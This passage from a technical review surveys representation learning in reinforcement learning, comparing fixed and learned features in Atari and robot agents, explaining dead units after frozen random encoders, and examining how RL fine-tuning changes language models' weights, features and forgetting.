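In PPO, Moalla and colleagues penalised changes in the weighted sums that enter the policy's last hidden layer during each round of updates. This raised the rank, reduced the number of dead units and kept the probability ratios closer to their limits. The agents no longer collapsed in Phoenix and NameThisGame, the two games where the effect was clearest. Sharing an encoder between the policy and value heads also helped in these games, but it made performance collapse in Gravitar, where rewards are rare. To test whether rare rewards were the reason, they randomly hid 90 percent of the rewards in Phoenix, and sharing an encoder became harmful there too.

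A remedy from February 2026 constrains the whole distribution of the features. Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, train features to spread equally in every direction and to follow a bell curve. The reason for equal spread is that a linear head has to keep up with moving targets. Along a direction in which the features have variance v, their analysis says that the error e in the head's weights changes at the rate

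−2ve − d/v

where d measures how fast the best weights are being pulled away by the changing targets. If d stays constant, the error settles at a size of d/(2v²). Cutting the variance from 1 to 0.1 makes the error in the weights 100 times as large. The effect on predictions is smaller, because a feature that barely varies contributes less, but it still grows about 32-fold. The analysis assumes a linear head and a fixed spread of features, which an ordinary encoder doesn't provide.

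With PQN, a recent relative of DQN, this training improved learning in 51 of 57 Atari games, by a median of 138 percent. The gains with PPO were smaller. Equalising the spread across directions without also imposing the bell curve worked less well, which suggests that using all directions evenly isn't enough. Saheb Pasand and colleagues also found higher rank and fewer dormant units, but all of these improved together, so the experiments can't show which change raised the scores.

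Pruning before training has a similarly broad effect. Ma and colleagues randomly removed up to 90 percent of a network's connections at the start and never restored them. This makes the weights sparse, but not necessarily the features. On the hardest tasks, large pruned networks scored up to 40 percent higher than large dense ones. They also had higher rank, fewer dormant value units and less interference between gradients. Resets considerably improved the large dense networks but not the pruned ones, which is fairly good evidence that the pruned networks had kept an ability to learn and the dense ones had lost it.

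However, an agent with a healthier-looking representation doesn't always perform better. Bu and colleagues repeated their Walker2d experiment with layer normalisation, which rescales the activity of each layer. The guard stopped none of the 32 normalised runs for divergence, compared with 17 of the 32 ordinary ones. The normalised networks also kept a high rank and had almost no dormant units. But in the 15 pairs where neither run diverged, the normalised networks had a median return of 84.8, compared with 251.7 for the ordinary networks.

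The evidence that deteriorating representations cause poor performance is therefore strongest for complete collapse. A policy whose features are zero in every state can't adapt its actions to the state, and preventing that collapse kept PPO from failing in two games. The benefits of resets also show that some networks lose an ability to learn, which fresh weights restore. The ReDo experiments come closest to showing that dormant units contribute to this loss, because reinitializing them helped while reinitializing other units hurt performance. No experiment has isolated the effect of a moderate fall in rank from other changes in the network's training, so such a fall may accompany poor learning without causing it.

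## Can fixed features match learned ones?

In 2015, an agent using hand-designed features scored about as well as the original DQN on Atari games. The features described the relative positions of colours on the screen, because tiling all the pixels was infeasible. Agents that learn their features have since scored far higher on Atari. Fixed features have remained more competitive on simulated robots, where the input is already a short list of useful measurements.

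### Coloured blobs in space and time

In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) asked whether DQN succeeds because of the features it learns or because of its network's design. DQN's convolutional network detects a pattern wherever it appears, takes four successive frames as input, and has small filters that suit the small objects in early video games. Liang and colleagues built similar properties into fixed features, one at a time, and trained only linear weights on them.

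They started from an older basis that divides the screen into 16 by 14 tiles. It has one feature for every combination of a tile and one of 128 colours, and the feature is 1 if the colour appears in that tile. They made three additions:

1. **Space:** a feature is 1 if two colours appear at a certain distance and direction from each other, such as yellow three tiles below red, anywhere on the screen.
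2. **Time:** similar features compare the current screen with the one five frames earlier, which shows where things are moving.
3. **Blobs:** the program groups neighbouring pixels of the same colour into blobs and uses the position of each blob's centre on a finer grid of 40 by 30 tiles.

The spatial features change which states the agent treats as similar. Suppose a ball is three tiles to the left of a paddle, and in another frame both are five tiles higher. In the older basis, the ball and paddle activate different features in the two frames, so nothing the agent learns about them in one frame carries over to the other. With the new features, "ball colour three tiles left of paddle colour" is 1 in both frames, so an update in one frame also changes the estimated value of the other.

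The table shows average scores over 24 runs of 200 million frames, next to the published DQN scores.

| Game | Space | Space and time | Space, time and blobs | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 18.9 |
| Breakout | 7.1 | 15.0 | 46.7 | 401.2 |
| Space Invaders | 505 | 583 | 723 | 1,976 |
| Asterix | 8,194 | 8,929 | 4,401 | 6,012 |
| Frostbite | 1,975 | 2,383 | 3,390 | 328 |
| Star Gunner | 1,355 | 1,020 | 1,228 | 57,997 |

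Adding time-based features raised the average score in 40 of 49 games. The full set, called Blob-PROST, beat both simpler sets in 29 games. It did much worse than both in Asterix, perhaps because the program merged separate objects into one blob.

Blob-PROST's median run beat DQN in 21 of the 49 games. DQN's results came from one run per game, scored at its best point during training, while Liang and colleagues scored their agents at the end of training. They conclude that Blob-PROST was competitive but probably slightly worse overall. They also suggest that the general form of DQN's features may matter more than the specific features it learns for each game.

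Blob-PROST has 114,702,400 possible features, but a Pong frame can have as few as six blobs, so the agent uses only a tiny share of those features. The features describe only pairs of blobs, which Liang and colleagues think is why the agent struggled in games like Breakout, where the layout of the whole screen matters. Adding triples would bring back the growth in the number of features that limits the classic bases. The most crowded frames in their tests had 412 blobs, which form 84,666 pairs but about 11.6 million triples.

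### A fairer comparison with DQN

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) repeated the comparison on 60 games, running Blob-PROST 24 times and DQN five times on each. To prevent agents from succeeding by memorising a fixed sequence of moves, the games used sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time.

| Game | Blob-PROST, 10M frames | DQN, 10M frames | Blob-PROST, 200M frames | DQN, 200M frames |
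|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,088 | 1,733 | 4,395 | 2,867 |
| Beam Rider | 1,149 | 694 | 2,232 | 5,701 |
| Freeway | 28.7 | 13.8 | 31.8 | 33.0 |
| Seaquest | 748 | 312 | 1,403 | 1,486 |
| Space Invaders | 458 | 212 | 760 | 824 |

DQN was ahead of the fixed-feature agent in fewer than 20 percent of the games after 10 million frames, but the two were about level after 100 million. One would expect this if DQN first has to use data to learn its features. But the agents also used different learning algorithms, so the features may not explain the whole difference.

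### How far learned agents have moved ahead

Researchers usually compare Atari agents by their human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

In Star Gunner, the human-normalized score is 0.06 for Blob-PROST and 5.98 for the 2015 DQN. A few scores as high as DQN's can dominate an average, so the median over games is more informative. Blob-PROST's middle-scoring run reached 75 percent of human performance in only 20 of 49 games, so its median over games is below 0.75. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports medians over 56 games of 1.77 for DQN, 2.33 for IMPALA (another learned agent) and 4.09 for its own method. The two studies probably used different evaluation rules, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

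Even the best learned agents had not matched the best human players. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the agent LBC with a mean human-normalised score of 112, but LBC's average is 77 percent on a scale that runs from random play to the human world record, with extreme scores capped.

Agents that learn their features also need much less data than they did in 2015. *NASDAQ* (2026) compares five recent agents after only 400,000 frames. Their mean human-normalised scores range from 0.54 to 1.25, and the best of them, DreamerV3, scored 82 in Boxing. The 2015 DQN scored 72 in that game after 200 million frames, and Blob-PROST scored 89. Blob-PROST's early lead over DQN is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with a current agent. But the newer agents differ from DQN in much more than their features, so we can't credit all of their progress to better representations.

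### Simple policies for simulated robots

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk. The robots' inputs were mainly joint positions and velocities. The simplest policy was linear, so each motor's torque was a weighted sum of the inputs, plus some noise for exploration. A second policy was linear in a set of fixed random features:

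yᵢ = sin(Pᵢ·s/ν + φᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is a list of random weights, φᵢ is a random shift and ν is roughly the average distance between two observations. Rajeswaran and colleagues call this a radial basis policy. With enough features, the overlap between two states approximates a bell-shaped function of the distance between them, as it would with closely spaced radial basis functions.

The designer chooses how many random features to use, so their number does not have to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The humanoid robot has 46 inputs, a position and a velocity for each of its 23 degrees of freedom, so even an order-1 Fourier basis would need 2^46 features, or about 70 trillion. The random version needed 500 features to give the best result on a harder walking task.

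The table compares the two simple policies' final scores, measured without exploration noise, with published results for neural networks trained with TRPO, the predecessor of PPO.

| Robot | Linear | Random features | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| Cheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
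| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

Random features beat the network on five of the six robots, but on only three when exploration noise was left on. It is therefore safer to say the two performed about equally than to say random features were better.

These tasks may also be too easy to show what a network can add. Each robot started upright or close to its normal gait, and after a small push it could fall and be unable to get up. Rajeswaran and colleagues made harder versions in which, for example, the walker sometimes started on the ground. The policy with 500 random features again did best, followed by the network. The linear policy could get up and move forward but did not learn to walk as efficiently. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that such simple policies are unrealistic for tasks with highly complex dynamics.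 The robots' sensors also already provided the kind of information that an encoder has to extract from images.

### Frozen random encoders as a fixed basis for images

A frozen random encoder applies the same idea to images without hand-designed features. In Norton's experiments, such an encoder turns the Atari screen into 3,136 features, and PPO trains everything after it. Two trained layers of 64 ReLU units come before the policy and value heads, so the agent can still build new features from the random ones, and the setup is not quite a fixed basis in the classic sense.

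In the July 2026 study, three Breakout agents of this kind scored 221, 351 and 303 after 400 to 853 million steps, compared with 388 for one agent with a trained encoder. When Norton tested the three with sticky actions, their scores fell to 130, 26 and 26. The agent with a trained encoder, which was the only one that had trained with sticky actions, scored 298.

With fixed encoders, 1 to 11 of the 64 units in the first trained layer stayed active in Pong, 19 to 26 in Breakout and 42 in Space Invaders. With trained encoders, the count was usually above 50. Norton took the count as a measure of a game's complexity. About five numbers describe the state of a Pong game (the position and velocity of the ball and the paddles), so a few units might be enough. Widening the layer from 32 to 128 units barely changed the count in Pong, which seemed to support this reading.

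### The offset, and why units died

Norton withdrew that conclusion four months later. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, traces the dead units largely to a property of the encoder's output called the offset:

offset = length of the average feature vector / √(sum of the features' variances)

The offset is large when all the feature vectors lie close together and far from zero. For example, four screens might have the feature vectors (11, 10), (9, 10), (10, 11) and (10, 9). Their average, (10, 10), has a length of 14.1, and the variances of the two features add up to 1, so the offset is 14.1.

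A ReLU unit with random weights and no bias almost always has a weighted sum that is positive for all four screens or negative for all four. Only about 3 percent of random weight directions give a mix of signs. About 48 percent give a negative sum for every screen, so the unit is dead from the start and ordinary training cannot revive it. Subtracting the average turns the screens into (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Every unit is then on for two screens and off for the other two, except in rare ties, and even then it is on for at least one.

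Pong has a large offset because most of its screen is a bright background that never changes. A random filter processes this background and the moving parts in the same way, so the encoder leaves the offset roughly unchanged. The median offset after the encoder was 27.5 in Pong, 2.9 in Breakout and 1.3 in Space Invaders. The games rank in the same order by number of active units.

Large training steps may also kill units. The Adam optimiser changes each weight by at most about the learning rate in one step. With 3,136 inputs of around 1 and a learning rate of 0.00025, a single step could shift a unit's weighted sum by up to about 0.8, enough to push it below zero for every screen. With 64 such inputs, the limit is about 0.016. Norton considers the evidence for this second cause weaker.

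### What happened when the average screen was removed

To test the offset, Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen before the screens reached the encoder. Norton trained the same six starting networks for 50 million steps on both the original and the adjusted screens, with the encoder either frozen or trainable. A unit counted as live if it switched on for at least 1 percent of screens.

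| Encoder and screens | Pong: live units | Pong: steps to a score of 18 | Breakout: live units | Breakout: average training score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, unaltered | 3–6 | not reached | 9–26 | 15–27 |
| Frozen, average subtracted | 59–63 | 3.3–4.6 million | 30–37 | 21–24 |
| Trained, unaltered | 63–64 | 2.8–4.6 million | 43–55 | 219–241 |
| Trained, average subtracted | 64 | 1.7–2.3 million | 42–53 | 226–254 |

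The same game with the same encoders can thus leave nearly all units dead or nearly all alive, so the count alone can't measure the game's complexity. Shifting the encoder's output without changing the screens had the same effect, with 56 to 63 units staying alive at a lower offset and only 2 or 3 at a higher one.

In Pong, the random features had contained the important information all along. A linear probe could read the positions of the ball and paddles from them with an R² of at least 0.83 (1 is perfect) on unaltered screens. The next layer seems to have been unable to learn from features so far from zero. When other studies use a random encoder as a baseline, as Wang and colleagues did in their tests of transfer, it may therefore do badly because of its offset and not because its features lack information. Norton tested only PPO, though, so this may not apply to the value-based agents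 that Wang and colleagues used.

A trainable encoder fixed the problem by itself. In Pong, its offset fell from at least 24 to about 0.4, mostly in the first 1.5 million steps.

In Breakout, training the encoder added about 200 points whether or not the average was subtracted. Norton does not know why. Subtracting the average left a larger offset in Breakout (about 3 to 4) than in Pong (0.7 to 0.8), so the random features may still have been hard to learn from. They may also have lacked something Breakout requires.

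Keeping more units alive did not always help either. When Norton cut the first trained layer's learning rate to 1/49 of its usual value in Breakout, 36 to 46 units survived but the agents scored lower. The lower learning rate could itself have slowed learning, but the result still fits Bu and colleagues' finding that dormancy did not usefully predict failure.

These results come from small networks and three games, mostly with one run per encoder and setting. Lowering the offset also made the layer's inputs smaller, and the game experiments can't separate the two effects. One image-classification test gives the complexity interpretation some support, since tasks with more classes left more units alive at the same offset, but in other tests harder tasks left fewer alive.

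### Do learned features escape the growth of fixed grids?

Networks might avoid the exponential growth of grids if an agent only ever meets a small, simply shaped part of the state space. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, prove a result of this kind for tasks such as robot control. Starting from one state, the states an agent can reach within a short time lie close to a smooth surface with at most

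2 × (number of action dimensions) + 1

dimensions, however many variables describe the state. Each action dimension contributes one direction in which it pushes the state, and another from how that push changes along the way. The last dimension comes from motion that continues without any action.

Tiwari and colleagues checked this on a simple system with one control and 3 to 10 state variables. Although a suitable sequence of controls can drive the system to any state, the states that randomly chosen network policies reached had an estimated dimension of at most 3. With ten divisions per variable, a grid over all ten variables has ten billion tiles, while one over a three-dimensional surface would need about a thousand. In four simulated robot tasks, the estimated dimension was also below the limit and far below the number of state variables.

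But the theorem does not show that learning the features is what avoids the growth. To make the proof possible, Tiwari and colleagues replace the policy network with an approximation that fixes the features at their random starting values and changes only the weights on them. A fixed basis can also benefit from the structure, since a tile coder that stores only the tiles the agent visits would need far fewer tiles.

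A smaller dimension can still be too large for a fixed grid. Cheetah has six action dimensions, so the limit is 13, and a grid with ten divisions along each of 13 dimensions would have ten trillion tiles. The surface can also bend and differ from place to place. The theorem covers only short times, very wide networks and environments without randomness.

In a more practical test, Tiwari and colleagues replaced one ordinary layer in soft actor-critic agents with a layer that encourages sparse features. On two tasks with a simulated dog, which has many joints, the ordinary agents failed to learn and the modified ones did far better, averaged over 16 runs. So an ordinary network does not automatically use the low-dimensional structure, even when its features can change. The experiment did not include a fixed basis, and it does not show that the new layer helped by finding the low-dimensional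 surface.

### Computation, stability and analysis

Fixed features can be much faster to compute. On the same processor, Blob-PROST made 56 to 300 decisions per second, depending on the game, while DQN made about 5. A graphics card closed much of this gap, raising DQN to about 330 frames per second, compared with 280 to 1,500 for Blob-PROST without one. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained their linear policies almost 20 times faster than networks. A frozen random encoder saves less computation because the agent still has to run it on every screen.

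Blob-PROST also learned more steadily than DQN. Its score peaked at the end of training in 50 of the 60 games, compared with 35 for DQN. But in three games, Blob-PROST's score fell significantly between 100 and 200 million frames. DQN had no significant drops, though they would have been hard to detect with only five runs per game. In Up 'n Down, many Blob-PROST runs improved steadily and then suddenly collapsed, so fixed features do not guarantee stable learning.

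Liang and colleagues point out that Q-learning can diverge even with linear features, so Rajeswaran and colleagues' statement that linear methods, including Q-learning, are guaranteed to converge is too broad. Liang and colleagues used Sarsa, which learns from current experience, partly because it diverges much less often than Q-learning on Atari games.

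## What does reinforcement learning change inside a language model?

Most of the agents described so far started from random weights, so their features came entirely from reinforcement learning. A language model already has features when reinforcement learning begins, because pretraining has taught it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to reproduce example answers, written by people or by another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the algorithm makes the well-rewarded ones more probable. The reward can come from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as comparing the result of a calculation with the correct one. The text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. Many of the studies below use GRPO, a variant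 of PPO that samples several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average, so it needs no value network.

Reinforcement learning could build new features in a language model, or it could mostly change how the model uses the features it already has. To find out, researchers compare the model before and after training.

### How many weights change?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models from before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. They define reinforcement learning broadly to include DPO and KTO, which usually learn from a fixed set of judged answers. In two cases they repeated the training but updated only the weights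 that had changed the first time. The resulting models scored at least as well as those from the original training, and their weights were nearly identical.

This kind of sparsity counts weights that stay the same, unlike the sparsity of tile coding, which counts features that are zero. A count of unchanged weights doesn't show that the model's features are sparse or that its states interfere less with each other.

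Much of this sparsity also comes from rounding. Language models usually run in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculate that rounding erases any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, or about 0.00004 for a weight of 0.01. A typical reinforcement learning step is about 0.000003, so it takes around 13 steps in the same direction to change the rounded weight. In their experiments, about 99 percent of the gradients were nonzero at each step, yet about 99 percent of the rounded weights stayed the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model with 30 billion weights. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained with more precise numbers, the sparsity vanished and performance stayed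 the same.

The percentage of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the tolerance researchers use. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001, which can hide real changes to small weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a tolerance proportional to the weight and found 36 to 92 percent unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent after SFT. They report 54 percent for the mathematics model DeepScaleR, whereas Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, report 77 percent for the same model and starting point using the fixed tolerance. They also report an SFT model with 60 percent of its weights unchanged and a reinforcement learning model with 47 percent, so the ranges for the two methods overlap.

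How many weights change may depend more on the training data than on the algorithm. When Mukherjee and colleagues used SFT to train a model on its own correct answers, 91 percent of the weights stayed the same. With DPO on answers unlike the model's own, only about 7 percent did. The optimiser matters too. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that plain gradient descent changes far fewer weights than the usual AdamW.

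### Where do the changes land?

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the layers fairly evenly, except for the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. Wu and colleagues found most of the changes in the middle layers and few in the token embedding layer or the output head, whereas SFT changed the output head considerably. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly changes the layers that compute the features, so it is not much like training a new head on a frozen encoder. However, those layers also determine how the model uses features from earlier layers.

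Different training runs tend to change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that started from the same weights but trained on different data with different algorithms. In one block of layers, about 58 percent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43 percent expected by chance. When they rearranged a model's weights without changing its outputs, the overlap disappeared. Which weights change therefore depends on how pretraining arranged them, not just on what the model computes.

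But the runs don't necessarily change those weights in the same way. Wu and colleagues found that the updates from two separate runs were almost orthogonal. For example, the updates (1, 1) and (1, −1) change the same two weights, but their inner product is zero. This near-orthogonality makes the models harder to merge. Merging two reinforcement learning models produced a model that was worse at school mathematics than the average of its parents, while merging two SFT models produced one that was better.

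### Does the model gain new features?

Many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in a feature, so Shenfeld and colleagues compared the models' representations directly instead of counting changed weights. They ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through each model and measured whether paragraphs that the original model represented similarly were still represented similarly after training. On a scale where 1 means the same arrangement, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, although both models had learned the new task about equally well. The paragraphs were unrelated to that task, so the features the model uses for it could have changed more.

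Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked at individual features. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning, using the same problems. They then fitted a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one list of features. Each feature has a separate vector for each model, and the lengths of these vectors show where the feature matters:

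specificity = length in trained model / (length in original model + length in trained model)

A score of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a score near 1 means only the trained model uses it. Most features scored close to 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT produced many features above 0.8 and nearly eliminated some of the original ones, while reinforcement learning did little of either. The pattern was similar in a Llama model. The crosscoder may miss features that don't fit its sparse description, so reinforcement learning may have added features that this method can't find.

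Shi and colleagues also tested whether particular features caused the improvement on other subjects. From five tests, they took the questions that only the reinforcement learning model answered correctly, and looked for features that were more active in it than in the original. The smaller model had 50 such features common to all five tests, and the larger one had 16. Setting these to zero made the trained models fail 14 to 46 percent of the questions. When the features were raised in the original models, those models correctly answered 12.5 to 56 percent of the questions they had missed.

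This suggests that the original models already had useful features that they didn't activate. But because of how the questions were chosen, the trained models could only get worse and the original ones could only improve. A random guess on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. The largest gains are harder to explain that way, and the effects also appeared on two tests that weren't used to choose the features.

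Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning reuses what a model already has. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies which found that models already have internal directions for backtracking before they learn to reason at length. In another study it describes, models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but the original models caught up when allowed many attempts. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces the gains to a minority of tokens whose probabilities changed a lot.

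Hu and colleagues also describe exceptions, in which models found solutions that the original models never produced. In artificial reasoning tasks, reinforcement learning helped on unfamiliar problems if supervised fine-tuning had first taught the basic skills. Combining existing skills can therefore produce new abilities, even if most of the features already existed.

### Values that a model represents but doesn't use

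If a model has useful information but acts on it badly, reinforcement learning could improve the model's behavior without building new features. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind between information and action in *Represented but Not Used*. They prompted three language models to cross a 5 by 5 grid with obstacles, and trained linear probes to read the value of each move from the models' activations. In 34 to 58 percent of the states, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2 percent.

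The probe learned from correct labels, and the activations also contained the map, so the probe may have computed some of the values itself. Changing the activations along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the model's choices. A different direction, learned from how activations change when values change, worked better, so the model seems to make some use of related information.

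The study gives only indirect evidence about what reinforcement learning changes, because it didn't compare models before and after training. A direct test would train the models on the grid with reinforcement learning and then repeat the probes. If the probes performed no better but the models chose better moves, training would have improved how the models use information they already had.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

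Training on a new task can damage earlier abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. They varied the training settings to compare SFT and reinforcement learning at similar performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning hardly lowered scores on unrelated tests, while SFT weakened earlier abilities as it improved performance on the new task. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the larger model's score on a common-sense test fell from 77.6 to 30.1 percent after SFT, but only to 76.1 percent after reinforcement learning.

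Shenfeld and colleagues explain this with the KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C:

| Model | A | B | C | KL divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Drops C, keeps the balance of A and B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Copies examples that always answer B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |

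Both trained models are always right, but the second has moved much further from the original model. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first solution because it trains on answers the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning reaches the correct policy that diverges least from the original model.

They tested the explanation on a small image classifier, where the divergence on the new task accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71 percent in the language models. SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its examples were chosen to minimise the divergence. In a language model, rewarding correct answers without penalising wrong ones preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore seems to come from training on the model's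 own answers, which also left most weights unchanged in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, question whether the divergence is enough to explain forgetting. They identified which of a model's attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, mattered for science questions. After SFT, 52 percent of those heads still mattered, compared with 68 percent after further training with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning model forgot less even though its divergence was larger. However, they measured the divergence on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one. The 52 percent is also only slightly more than chance would produce, because the method selected 46 percent of all heads in the SFT model, and a random selection of that size would include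 about 46 percent of the original ones.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the main contrary result in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained models that take images and text on five recent tasks in a row, including navigation, medical questions and financial charts. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-4B, which averaged 59.5 percent on the other tests before training. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is their own method.

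| Method | Average just after learning each task | Average after all five | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

Reinforcement learning still forgot less than SFT, but it forgot a lot. Penalising divergence on the current task did not reliably help across three model sizes. Luo, Wang and colleagues argue that the divergence on earlier tasks is what matters, and prove that

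loss of reward on the old task ≤ B √(H × KL / 2)

where B is the range of the reward, H the maximum answer length in tokens and KL the average divergence per token on the old task. The limit is loose. With rewards from 0 to 1, answers of up to 1,000 tokens and a divergence of only 0.001, it still allows a loss of 0.71.

CPO penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights barely reduced forgetting, which suggests that much of it comes from changes to particular weights.

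### How far do findings from small agents carry over?

The results on forgetting don't directly apply to agents like DQN. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) fine-tuned pretrained robot models with reinforcement learning on one task after another and found little forgetting, whereas earlier work on such sequences had found a lot. Forgetting returned when the researchers removed the pretrained model, stopped training on the model's own current behaviour, or dropped LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. An agent that starts from random weights has no pretrained model, and DQN also learns from a replay buffer of past behaviour rather than from its current behaviour alone. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't study algorithms like DQN, so their explanation may not apply to it.

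The theories about bootstrapping are even harder to apply to language models. GRPO has no value network and no bootstrapped targets, so the argument that TD learning first fits sharp differences between successive states doesn't apply to it. PPO can train a language model together with a value function, but the studies here don't show whether that changes the model's features as it does in a game agent. They mostly compare weights, similarities and individual features, and don't test whether units become dormant or whether the effective rank of the features falls during long training.

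The formula for interference in a whole network applies to language models, because it holds for any small gradient step. But how much the gradients overlap and whether the changes do harm depend on the features, which pretraining has already shaped in a language model.
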